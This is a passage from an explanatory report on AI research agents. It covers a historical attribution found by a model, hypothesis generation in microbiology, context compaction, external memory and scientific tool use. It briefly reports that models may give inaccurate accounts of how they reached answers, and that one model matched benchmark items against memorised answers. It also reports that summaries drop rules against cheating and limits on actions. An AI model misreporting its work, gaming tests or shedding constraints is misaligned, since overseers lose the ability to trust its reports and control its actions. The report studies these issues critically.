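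unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026) describes how the model got there. It used the dated drawings to rule out the two suggested artists, then searched the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant. A volume of letters published about a century ago led it on to Fort St Joseph, a British post on the Great Lakes. It found the last piece in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul, about French families who went into exile after the Revolution, where a footnote mentioned a travel diary by Chabot. Historians of the fur trade would not normally read such a thesis. The model suggested that Humphries order copies of the diary, which Cleveland State University holds on microfilm.

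The dates fit well. Frobisher noted that Chabot left Lachine, near Montreal, on 6 June 1808, according to Volný's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis*. One of the drawings, dated 8 June, shows Chaudière Falls, in what is now Ottawa.

Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) explains that the model itself gave the account of the footnote when Humphries asked it afterwards how it had found the diary. Language models sometimes describe steps they did not take, so the model's account of how it found the diary is less certain than its answer.

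Humphries ordered the scans. The handwriting in the diary matched the captions in the sketchbook, and the itinerary matched the dated drawings. In the entry for 18 June 1808, after reaching Fort St Joseph, Chabot wrote "I took a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears in one of the drawings.

That entry is the strongest part of the case. GeekWeek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* reports that other travellers were on the same route at about the same time, and that Humphries judged the handwriting himself although he says he is no expert. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if another man with similar handwriting had sketched the same fort from the same place on the same journey. Almost any wrong name would have failed this check, and the only cost was some scans. Few proposed links in medicine can be tested so cheaply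 and decisively.

Humphries later repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which proposed Chabot after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. The agreement between models from two companies makes a lucky guess less likely. But Fable's answer alone would have been much less useful for research, because a historian would have had a plausible name and no obvious way to test it.

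The attribution also lacks outside confirmation. A Yale librarian welcomed the discovery, but unwire.hk reported in late November that the library had taken no formal step. According to the Russian article *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года*, Yale's catalogue still listed the artist as unknown and nobody had published an independent check. Another historian could check the attribution fairly easily by comparing the diary with the sketchbook, which Yale has put online.

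The success rate is also unknown. Humphries tried several open questions about the fur trade, including the sketchbook, and on others the model often offered only cautious guesses, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti*. By the grades set out earlier, this ability is *shown once*, with unusually good evidence for the one success.

Ana Lucia Araujo, a historian at Howard University, disputed that the find was a significant discovery. Twitchy's *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery* (2026), an article on a partisan American site, reproduces her exchange with Humphries. She wrote that it was a discovery only for someone who did not study the period or know its French sources. Humphries agreed that Chabot's family was well known in French history, but said that, to his knowledge, nobody had cited the diary in work on the Canadian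 fur trade or connected Chabot with the sketchbook. He offered to correct the record if he was wrong. He also considers the diary important in itself, because it is 162 pages long and comes with extracts from fur-company papers whose originals may have been destroyed.

Araujo's objection would be serious if a specialist in French exiles had already known who drew the sketches. Otherwise, it describes what is normal in this kind of work. Fish oil researchers knew the papers on fish oil, but nobody had noticed that the papers were relevant to a disease other people studied.

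When he announced the find, Humphries wrote that he had "basically acted as the research assistant" while the model conducted the investigation from end to end. That is a fair description of the search, but he also chose a question that surviving documents could answer and judged whether the diary settled it. He told an interviewer that people could have done the search too, but that checking the several hundred names in the sources by hand would take years. The model's advantage was partly its wide knowledge and partly that it checked every name.

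The case is limited evidence about crossing disciplines because the model moved between two specialisms within history, both of which work with diaries, letters and names. A fur-trade historian who happened on Reboul's footnote would have understood it immediately. Many of the links that scientists hope for are between fields whose members can barely read each other's papers.

### Gene transfer in bacteria

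The best-known scientific example came in early 2025, when Google's co-scientist addressed a puzzle about pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had been working on it for years.

Some of these pieces travel with the help of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that contains its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA into it. The Imperial researchers were studying a family of mobile DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which can make their own shells but have no tails and must take them from phages. Nearly identical cf-PICIs are found in several species of bacteria. Since each tail fits only certain bacteria, it is hard to see how they got into all of these species.

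The researchers had found the explanation by experiment but had not published it. Bacteria release the shells without tails, and the shells can then pick up tails from phages that infect other species, which lets the same DNA enter different hosts.

The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle and asked it to explain how cf-PICIs came to be in so many species. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses. The top one was that the shells interact with tails from a wide range of phages, which matched the main point of the unpublished finding. Gottweis and colleagues present this as an independent rediscovery. Since the experiments were not yet public, the system cannot have copied the conclusion from a paper about them.

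However, the system started close to the answer. The material it was given included the Imperial researchers' 2023 paper, whose title says that this family of islands "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". *New Scientist* reported this in March 2025, and Penadés told the magazine that everything the system needed had already been published, though in separate pieces. The system therefore had information from the start that tails were important, but the 2023 paper lacked the idea that they could come from phages outside the original cell, including those of other species.

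At the time of that paper, the researchers assumed that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell, which delayed them in finding the answer. The co-scientist may have avoided this assumption through good scientific judgement, by evaluating it and finding it unnecessary, or through a lucky oversight, by never taking it into account. Either could have produced the same hypothesis.

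The result is best described as a combination of earlier findings, with a modest step towards a new mechanism. The system proposed that shells could use many kinds of tail, and the laboratory work showed how they came to do so. The result is also weak evidence that AI systems can connect disciplines, because the question, the earlier papers and the answer all belong to the same narrow area of microbiology.

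The question had another advantage over real research questions because the people who wrote it already knew the answer. They knew that an answer existed and which background was relevant, and even a careful description can give something away by what it includes. Humphries could not have hinted at Chabot in this way because he had never heard of him, and the names he did mention were wrong. But the Imperial researchers had experimental proof of their mechanism before the system proposed it, which is stronger evidence than an attribution that no second historian has checked. Neither case shows how many wrong hypotheses a laboratory would have to test for each correct one.

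### Measuring the ability

No test from 2026 appears to measure interdisciplinary reasoning both directly and well. *Humanity's Last Exam* covers many subjects, but a system can answer a question in one subject without drawing on the others. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra led with scores for mathematics, abstract puzzles and attacks on software. None of these scores shows whether a model would notice that a paper on rubber is relevant to research on fish.

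Swanson's discoveries used to be a natural test for programs that look for links. They are of little use for testing language models, which have read a great deal about fish oil and Raynaud's and can recall the answer. A common alternative is to give a system only the papers published before a certain date and see whether it predicts connections that appear later. This works for a simple program, but a language model may have learned about the later papers in training. The scoring also counts a true link as false if nobody has investigated it yet, and a system can score well by predicting which combinations of topics are about to become fashionable.

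The sketchbook and cf-PICI cases suggest a better test design, because the model could not have read the decisive evidence, which was in an undigitised diary in one case and an unpublished experiment in the other. Archives and laboratories could contribute a hundred or so such questions before releasing the answers. Half the questions would need facts from two distant fields, and the other half would need the same number of steps but facts from only one field. A lower score on the first half would then suggest that the model has difficulty connecting fields. People who have not seen the answers should write the background to the questions, to avoid giving hints.

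Such a test would also have to count wrong answers, because a system that names the right artist after proposing fifty others has left most of the work to the historian. It would help to include some questions that the available sources can't answer, and to credit models that say so. Researchers could then run each model twice, once with the relevant papers in its context window and once with only a search engine. A model that succeeded only in the first run could combine facts but not find them, and a scientist who already knew which two papers to combine would have little need for it.

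## How do they keep track of a project too long for the model's memory?

A model can connect two findings only if both are in its context window, and a long project produces far more text than a window can hold. Suppose a project draws on 1,500 scientific papers. A typical paper has about 10,000 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), so the collection has about 15 million. *The Position Curse* (2026), a study of how models find items in lists, gives the windows of two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as 1 million and 1,050,000 tokens. A window of that size would hold about 100 of the papers, with no room for instructions or results.

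An agent's own work fills the window too, because every command, error message and table of results becomes part of the text. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run of a long programming task produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. A project that ran for months would overflow the window many times even if it involved no reading.

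Developers can make the model's context window longer, summarise the work so far, store it outside the model, or divide the project among several agents. Most research systems combine these methods.

### Longer windows

A longer context window lets the model work from the original text, so the agent does not have to summarise it or look it up. But models use long inputs less well than short ones. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* showed that models tended to miss information in the middle of a long input. The models it tested are now several generations old, but tests from 2026 still show accuracy falling as inputs grow.

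*ATLAS* (2026) tests 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost about the same number of points each time the input length doubled. Beyond that, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued to decline gradually, while others dropped sharply. GLM-4.7 scored 30.1 at 128,000 tokens, 7.0 at 256,000 and 5.8 at 1 million. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. The advertised size of a model's context window is therefore the most text it will accept, which may be much more than it can handle well.

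Long inputs also seem to make models invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With the longer inputs, the median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, and most models more often made up answers about things not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of such answers rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent. That model is no longer among the best, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

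Models sometimes fail even after finding the right place in a long text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested whether models could find sequences in a long list that met certain logical conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on most versions of the task, and open models scored close to zero on most. In their reasoning, the open models sometimes reached the correct part of the list, expressed uncertainty, and then repeated the same line until they ran out of tokens.

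High scores on such tests also warrant some caution. *LCM* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the public dataset behind the questions and matched all 3,182 items against the known answers. The researchers excluded every task where they saw this. Without the model's written reasoning, they might have mistaken its memory of the dataset for careful reading.

A model's accuracy can fall as its input gets longer, even when the input contains all the relevant information. Developers call this *context rot*. According to *Slipstream* (2026), reported losses in accuracy range from 13.9 to 85 per cent, and many agent systems therefore shorten the text well before the context window is full.

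### Compaction and its losses

Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary. When the conversation reaches a set size, often 90 to 95 per cent of the window, the harness has a model summarise the work. It then discards the conversation, opens a fresh window containing the summary, and prompts the agent to continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes several variations. Google's Gemini CLI prompts for a summary with fixed headings, and the open-source harness OpenCode also deletes old tool results. After a compaction, OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

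*KVMem* (2026) gives a simple mathematical reason for the loss. Because a summary is shorter than the original, some different histories must have the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between those histories, it can't be answered from the summary. In the coho search, a summary that left out the early removal of 6PPD would have read the same as one from a project in which 6PPD had never been present.

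The agent also cannot notice the gap, because errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes this point and adds that the errors appear just when the agent has little space left to correct them.

Repeated summarising makes the problem worse. If each summary keeps a fraction *r* of the details that will matter later, *r*ⁿ of them remain after *n* summaries. When each summary keeps 95 per cent, only about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰) remain after 20 summaries. To keep 90 per cent after 20 summaries, each would have to keep about 99.5 per cent. Twenty is a realistic number, since OpenAI's models went through 15 to 28 summaries per run when Salle and colleagues set the harness to summarise at 160,000 tokens.

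The formula assumes that every summary loses the same share, which does not quite match their results. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. The instructions included three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2 per cent would have survived ten rounds, but about a third did. After the first round, the average loss was only about 7 per cent per summary. Perhaps a rule that one summary states clearly is easy for the next to copy, in which case the first summary would be the most important one to check.

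### External memory and helper agents

External memory keeps the details in files or databases, and the agent loads only those it needs. To find them, many systems use *retrieval*. Software splits the documents into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The model does the same with the agent's question. The software compares the question's embedding, *q*, with each passage's embedding, *d*, often by the cosine of the angle between them, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|), and puts the closest passages into the context window.

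Splitting the 1,500 papers into 500-token passages would make 30,000 entries. Loading the best 40 would take 20,000 tokens, or 2 per cent of a 1-million-token window. Many systems add a keyword search, because embeddings are less dependable for exact names and formulas.

Retrieval works best when the question resembles the answer. Zhenyu Tian found 6PPD only by looking for near matches to the formula of the coho poison, and a search for the exact formula would not have found a note on 6PPD. A full record also does not help unless the agent realises that it contains something worth looking up. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each summary and told the agent where it was. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine-learning papers, two of the models did no better with the file than without it. The score of a third, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from 0.38 to about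 0.24. The test used only three papers, so the fall may be partly chance.

Developers can also divide the material among agents. Twenty agents could each read 75 papers, or 750,000 tokens, and return a 5,000-token summary, leaving the orchestrator only 100,000 tokens to read. This is a steep reduction, but it happens only once. The agents have to guess what will matter to the others, and could easily leave out details like the two formulas that Tian compared. If they also save detailed notes, the orchestrator can at least consult those.

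### Four research systems and what happened without their records

Several research systems from 2026 keep a structured record outside the model, as does Kosmos, a system for analysing scientific data. The developers of four of them also ran *ablations*, removing one part of the system to see how much it contributed.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system that reproduces machine-learning papers and enters data-science competitions. An orchestrator decides which stage needs attention and calls a specialist agent to read the paper, plan, write code or run experiments. The specialist receives a short instruction and a map of the project's shared files. It opens the files it needs, does the work, saves the details to the shared files and returns a brief summary. The orchestrator therefore never has to keep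 the whole project in its context window.

How agents can change a file depends on its purpose. They can add to the experiment logs but not overwrite them, so failed attempts stay on record. They can update plans and analyses, but the older versions remain available. Only short-lived information, such as what the system is currently doing, disappears when an agent replaces it.

Each task had a 24-hour limit. In one 23-hour run, AiScientist went through 74 rounds of experiments without human help and improved its best result 18 times. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, its score for reproducing papers fell from 33.73 to 27.32 out of 100, and the share of competitions in which it earned a medal fell from 81.82 to 50 per cent. It still produced valid entries, so the files mainly helped it improve solutions that already worked.

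*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system that records a project as a tree of ideas, with broad directions near the root and specific changes to test on the branches. Each entry contains a hypothesis, the lesson from testing it, and links to the code and the score. A coordinator rereads the tree at the start of every cycle, so it does not depend on a compressed memory of the conversation. It then adds a few ideas and gives the most promising ones to separate agents. When the results come back, it also revises the lessons higher up the tree, so one failed experiment can become a warning about a whole direction.

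One of Arbor's tasks was to improve a program that answers hard questions by searching the web. Arbor first tried checking the answers more strictly, which helped. Later experiments showed that a checker could judge the answers it received but rarely recover one that the search had missed, so Arbor turned to collecting evidence from several independent searches. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 45.33 to 67.67 per cent. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code, with the same 48-hour limit, reached 50 and 53.33 per cent. Arbor's figure is probably a little too high, because Arbor used that separate set to decide which changes to keep.

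Jin and colleagues tested the tree on the same 22 competitions that the AiScientist team used. The full system won medals in 18 of them (82 per cent). It won 14 medals (64 per cent) with a flat list of experiments instead of the tree, and 12 (55 per cent) with the tree but without lessons passing up the branches. The two-medal difference between the flat list and the tree without lessons could easily be chance.

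*InternAgent-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system for several sciences that has three kinds of memory. The first stores ways of working that succeeded or failed on earlier problems. The second stores each attempt in the current project, with its result and whether it was an improvement. The third stores general lessons from across projects and a map of ideas already explored, which the system uses to favour objectives that differ from earlier ones.

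Its evidence about memory is more limited. The only ablation with overall scores removed the stored ways of working and used GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Without this memory, accuracy on the medium-difficulty questions fell from 89.53 to 84.88 per cent, a difference of about four questions, and the average number of tool calls rose from 18.52 to 22.69. However, GAIA questions are much shorter than a research project. The evidence for the memory of attempts consists of curves that rise less steadily without it, and the evidence for the general lessons consists of case studies.

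JANUS, a system that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe in *JANUS*, also records its expectations. It keeps a graph of proposals and results, together with a *world model*, which here means a language model that predicts how useful each proposed experiment will be. The prediction combines the expected improvement *I*, the information *G* that the experiment would provide and the opportunities *E* that it would open up:

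(*I* + *βG* + *γE*) / (1 + *β* + *γ*)

The system raises or lowers *β* and *γ* as the work progresses. Suppose one proposal scores 0.8 for improvement, 0.2 for information and 0.1 for opportunities, and another scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. If *β* and *γ* are both 0.2, the first, safe proposal wins by 0.61 to 0.46. If both are 1, the second, exploratory one wins by 0.67 to 0.37. After each experiment, JANUS compares the result with the prediction and records what it has learned as *skills*, reusable instructions for later rounds.

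Liu and colleagues gave the system five hours for each of 30 machine-learning tasks. They ran the ablations on three further tasks, one of which was to predict the traits of maize plants from their genes and growing conditions. Removing the world model caused a large drop in performance on all three. Charts show that progress was slower throughout when the agents that proposed and wrote experiments could not update their skills, and that it stalled more often when the world model could not update its own.

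Liu and colleagues also ran Arbor on the 30 tasks, using the same language model for every system. Arbor scored 37.34, slightly below Codex at 38.91, and JANUS scored 41.07. Arbor's large lead over Codex in its developers' tests did not appear when this other team ran it. However, Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own system doing well, and Arbor had only five hours, compared with 48 in its developers' tests.

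In most of these tests, the system soon received a score showing whether an attempt had worked. The coho researchers had no such score to show that investigating tyres was better than investigating metals. The ablations are good evidence that records help an agent improve something measurable over a day or two, but much weaker evidence that they help with research where nobody can measure progress until the end.

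### How well does the context survive?

A system can lose track of a project by forgetting a fact, losing sight of its goal, or acting on a conclusion that later work has overturned. Existing tests provide the most evidence about forgotten facts.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AiScientist's, tests how well twelve models summarise an agent's work so far. The researchers chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through and had one of the twelve models cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the successful run had needed. On average it finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks. The table gives the percentage for the four best models and the weakest.

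| Model that wrote the summary | Web search | Programming | Office tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

There were only 25 office tasks, so that column is the least certain. The test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the models that Humphries used on the sketchbook. The test was also deliberately severe. The average history ranged from about 9,000 tokens in programming to 123,000 in the office tasks, which would have fitted easily into a modern context window. The agent also had no spare steps to recover anything the summary left out. Agents in ordinary use should lose less from a single compaction.

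The results depended heavily on where the information was stored. In web search, most of the evidence existed only in the conversation, and the average success rate fell from 52.9 per cent when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 34.6 per cent when it came at three-quarters. In programming, the rate rose from 64 to 86.1 per cent. A programming agent's progress is saved in its code files, which compaction does not change. Even without any history or summary, the agent completed 71.9 per cent of the programming tasks from the three-quarter point, compared with 15.6 per cent when it had to start from the original files.

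This helps to explain why Salle and colleagues found so little damage in much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse with earlier summarising, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench with the 160,000-token limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more. The agents in these tests had a fixed objective and saved their work to disk, so they could recover most of what a summary omitted. The team ran only a handful of tasks, twice each, so it could have missed small losses. In research, it helps to save evidence to files as it arrives, because a literature review that exists only as a conversation is much more fragile than a half-finished program.

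Compaction preserves goals better than the limits that come with them. In the ProgramBench runs, agents' summaries kept the task of rebuilding a program but left out the rules against cheating. Salle and colleagues also examined real sessions between programmers and agents, and found that summaries lost instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They cite another test, mostly of open models, in which constraints such as not deleting emails without confirmation survived about 17 per cent of the time. A research agent's summary might similarly keep the goal of finding a toxin but lose the permit's limit on how many fish can be used. Harnesses can prevent some of this by copying the original instructions into every new window, but that would miss any instructions a scientist adds halfway through the project.

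Evidence on overturned conclusions is much scarcer. The closest evidence is an analysis of failures in *CompAct-Bench*. When a summary left out facts, the agent often repeated earlier work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early. Doubts are easy to lose in a summary because words such as "probably" and "in one test" seem unnecessary.

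None of these tests includes the harder case of a conclusion that was reasonable at the time but later proved wrong. Scholz and colleagues, for example, concluded in their 2011 paper that the coho syndrome appeared to be specific to adults. An agent searching a log for the effect of road runoff on young coho might find both that conclusion and the experiments that overturned it, and the older entry might match the question better. AiScientist's versioned files could handle this if an agent revised the main analysis and noted why. But somebody has to notice that the new result contradicts the old one, perhaps years after the first entry.

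### Can notes replace learning?

A deeper objection to relying on records is that they may not capture the skill that comes with practice. A language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are set in training and normally stay fixed while an agent works on a project, so anything the agent learns has to be saved as text and reread later. A chemist who spends two years separating tyre chemicals gets better at it, and much of what she learns, such as a sense of which signals are noise, is difficult to write down. An agent with a cleared window may read her notebooks in seconds, but like a new colleague, it lacks the skill she gained through practice.

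The reply is that text can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights, and that science already relies on records, which help laboratories continue when their members leave. People can also read and correct notes when a project takes a wrong turn. If developers had trained a model on the mistaken conclusion that the coho syndrome was specific to adults, removing that conclusion would have been much harder than editing a file.

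AiScientist provides some of the best evidence for this reply. In its developers' tests, it reproduced papers slightly better with two relatively cheap models than Codex did with GPT-5.5, at less than half the cost per task. It scored 30.52 with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.73 with GLM-5, against 29.45 for Codex. AiScientist's organisation into specialists also helped, since it did better than a simpler agent even without the shared files. The JANUS ablations also support the reply. The loop that Liu and colleagues describe updates written skills without changing the language model, and the system improved more slowly when it could not revise those skills.

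A system can also keep what it has learned in software. After Arbor had improved its web-search program without changing any model's weights, Jin and colleagues froze the program and tested it on two other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 25.5 to 31.5 per cent on *Humanity's Last Exam* and from 61 to 69 per cent on DeepSearchQA, although the second gain is less convincing because each DeepSearchQA figure has an uncertainty of more than 6 points.

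Other results fit the objection better. On the 30 tasks, JANUS scored about 2 points more than Codex when both used the same language model. Replacing DeepSeek-V4 Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol inside JANUS added almost 6 points. The model's training therefore made more difference than how the system organised its experience during the project. This is only indirect evidence, because the two models differ in many ways and neither was trained on the project's own records. A fair test would compare the same model with and without that extra training, and none of these papers reports one.

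Some developers already train models to handle their notes better. Salle and colleagues mention that Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its Composer model to summarise its own work. This could make future records more useful, but Composer's weights would still stay the same from one project to the next.

Arbor's attempt to improve the training of a small language model shows that a good record can reveal the need for a new approach without supplying one. Arbor tested 150 ideas, of which 15 improved on the starting point and 9 became part of the final version. By the end, it had correctly recorded that adjusting one setting at a time was no longer helping much and that a larger change was needed. According to Jin and colleagues, nothing in the tree could produce that change automatically. Nor could the coho researchers' records have supplied Tian's idea of looking for a parent chemical.

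## Can they choose and combine scientific tools?

Most of the results in a project's records come from tools. A language model can explain how to calculate the energy of a molecule, but it needs a program to get an accurate figure. The model has to choose the program, give it valid input and interpret the output, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

### One tool call, step by step

*LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a language model run calculations on a supercomputer. One of its simplest tools uses a program called BigDFT to find the energy of a water molecule. BigDFT uses density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for calculating the energy of a molecule or material from the distribution of its electrons.

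Before work starts, the harness gives the model a description of the tool that lists its name, its purpose and the five values the model must supply. One value is the spacing of the grid BigDFT calculates on. A finer grid is more accurate but takes longer. Three values set how much of the supercomputer to use. The last switches on a *dry run*, in which BigDFT checks the input and estimates how much memory the full calculation would need, without running it.

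Suppose a chemist asks for the energy. The model writes a request in a fixed format, giving the tool's name and settings such as a grid spacing of 0.35, one node (one of the supercomputer's machines) and the dry run switched on. Ordinary software then puts these values into a prepared script, copies the files to the supercomputer, submits the job to the queue, waits for it to finish and returns the output with any error messages. The model cannot log in to the supercomputer or rewrite the script.

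The harness puts the output into the context window, and the model decides what to do next. If the dry run found no problem, the model can resend the request with the dry run switched off. If the job needs too much memory, the model can request more nodes.

### A chain of four tools

Research usually takes several tools in succession. Suppose an agent is looking for a tyre additive to replace 6PPD, the source of the coho poison. The new additive must also react with ozone before the rubber does. The agent searches the literature and finds measured reaction rates for 12 related compounds. It then queries a chemical database for the structures of those 12 and of 200 similar compounds. For each one, it runs a simulation to calculate the energy change of the reaction with ozone:

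Δ*E* = *E*(products) − *E*(additive) − *E*(ozone)

Finally, it fits a statistical model relating the calculated energies to the 12 measured rates, uses it to predict rates for the other 200 compounds, and suggests a few for chemists to test.

The agent could easily choose the wrong tools for its real purpose. No tool in this chain measures toxicity, so the best candidate might protect tyres well and still kill fish.

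Confusing units can also produce a wrong result. The coordinates in Dawson and colleagues' water example are in bohr, a unit equal to about 0.529 ångströms, and correctly put the oxygen and hydrogen atoms 1.81 bohr apart. A program that read the same numbers as ångströms would make the bonds almost twice as long, and could still return an energy. Settings matter because Δ*E* is a small difference between large numbers. If each energy is about 1,000 units and the difference is 1, an error of 0.1 per cent in one energy is as large as the difference itself. Using the same settings throughout helps because some of the errors then cancel.

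Some errors produce no warning. For example, fifteen simulations might fail, and the agent's script might leave those compounds out. If the omitted compounds were all large molecules, the final list would favour small ones for no chemical reason.

The agent may also trust a prediction outside the range where the tool is valid. A formula fitted to 12 close relatives of 6PPD may be useless for a very different additive, but the software will return a rate for any energy it receives. This mistake is harder to catch than a crash because the number looks as reasonable as the others.

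### What molecular docking adds

Corin Wagen (2026), in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, disagrees with people who expect general models to make much of this software unnecessary by writing their own simulations or reasoning from first principles. He works on simulation software for chemistry and materials science, and acknowledges that this biases him.

One of his examples is *docking*, which drug researchers use to see how a small molecule might sit in a pocket on the surface of a protein. Docking software tries the molecule in many positions and scores each one. A language model mostly works with text, such as a list of atomic coordinates for the protein and a line of letters and symbols for the molecule. It is hard to tell from these whether the molecule will fit, even for expert chemists.

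The model might predict that a molecule will fit the pocket where a protein binds ATP, which carries energy in cells. If a docking program shows that the molecule is too big, the model can drop the idea or propose a smaller molecule before anyone spends money on laboratory work. The program calculates the fit separately, so it is less likely to repeat the model's mistake than the model is when rereading its own reasoning.

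But docking is poor at predicting how strongly a molecule will bind, as Wagen points out. An agent could fairly safely use it to reject molecules that are too large, but ranking the rest by docking score and calling the top one the strongest drug would mean relying on those poor predictions.

Specialised tools also save effort. To simulate a protein's movements, an agent has to decide how to add missing hydrogen atoms, how to approximate the forces between atoms, and how long to let the system settle. Wagen thinks current models can often make these decisions, but that working them out at every step slows a large project and fills the context window. A tool with sensible choices built in avoids this, and the record of calls to it lets scientists see what the agent did.

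His own evidence is mixed, since Claude can predict nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shifts, which chemists use to work out structures, about as accurately as two widely used chemistry programs. He would still use a dedicated prediction model because it is faster and easier to improve with new data, and he expects the best ones to be more accurate than Claude.

A simulation can also run without errors and give the wrong answer. Density functional theory (DFT) programs approximate how electrons affect one another. A finer grid reduces the numerical error but not the error from this approximation, so the result can converge on the wrong value. An agent has to know to compare the result with an experiment or a more accurate method, because only that would reveal the error.

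### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Two early systems showed that a general model could operate chemistry tools. One, Coscientist, let GPT-4 search the web, read equipment manuals, run programs and send instructions to laboratory robots. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who published it in 2023, asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up suitable conditions and wrote the instructions, but used a nonexistent command for a heating device. It corrected the command after consulting the manual, and both reactions gave the intended products.

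ChemCrow, which Bran, Cox and colleagues published in 2024, gave GPT-4 eighteen chemistry tools. The system planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, which an automated laboratory then made. The team also compared ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 without the tools. Chemists could tell which answers were chemically sound, but GPT-4 acting as a judge could not reliably distinguish ChemCrow's answers from clearly wrong ones. This is a reason not to rely on a general model as the only check on its own tool use.

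In both cases the chemistry was real, but the number of examples was small. They are best classed as *shown once*.

### LARA: checking the work before it runs

A fixed tool is safe because people have decided in advance what it can do, but this also makes it inflexible. Suppose a chemist wants the energy needed to separate a water molecule into atoms:

2*E*(H) + *E*(O) − *E*(H₂O)

The three calculations must use compatible settings. The chemist may then want to repeat them with three approximations, four grid spacings and two treatments of the inner electrons, which makes 24 versions. Developers could build a separate tool for each version or one tool with very many settings, but neither would help with a variation they had not foreseen.

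LARA, the system Dawson and colleagues built, lets models write new code for the calculation and checks the code before submitting the job. A large model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, interprets the request in physical terms. A smaller one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, handles narrower steps using examples from a BigDFT training course. Software checks that the code is valid Python and that the BigDFT functions it uses exist, then does a dry run. If any check fails, the model receives the error message, revises the code and tries again.

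In one example, the model used a nonexistent function to find the centre of mass of a water molecule. The dry run exposed the mistake, and the model found a valid alternative in the documentation. In another, the code gave a hydrogen atom a spin polarisation of 2, which is physically impossible because hydrogen has only one electron. The code was valid Python and used real functions, so only the physics checks built into BigDFT could catch the error. BigDFT also reported the problem clearly, and a vaguer error message would have been much less useful.

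In a harder test, LARA had to calculate how strongly a water molecule binds to a titanium dioxide surface, in a structure of 291 atoms. The dry run estimated that the largest calculation would need about 197 gigabytes of memory in a single process. The user planned to run four processes on each node, within a limit of about 26 gigabytes per node, or 6,656 megabytes per process. Two more dry runs showed that eight nodes would need 6,935 megabytes per process, slightly over the limit, and that ten would need 5,473, so the agent recommended ten. Judging by those two figures, nine would probably have been enough, but ten was a safe choice and kept the job from running out of memory.

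Dawson and colleagues say that even a 95 per cent success rate is not enough on a supercomputer, where failed jobs waste expensive time. They do not report a success rate for LARA or a final binding energy for the titanium dioxide case. They acknowledge that code can pass the dry run and still use a poor method. They planned a review stage to check whether the calculation suits the scientific question, but had not yet built it.

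### AgentJet: supervising experiments for days

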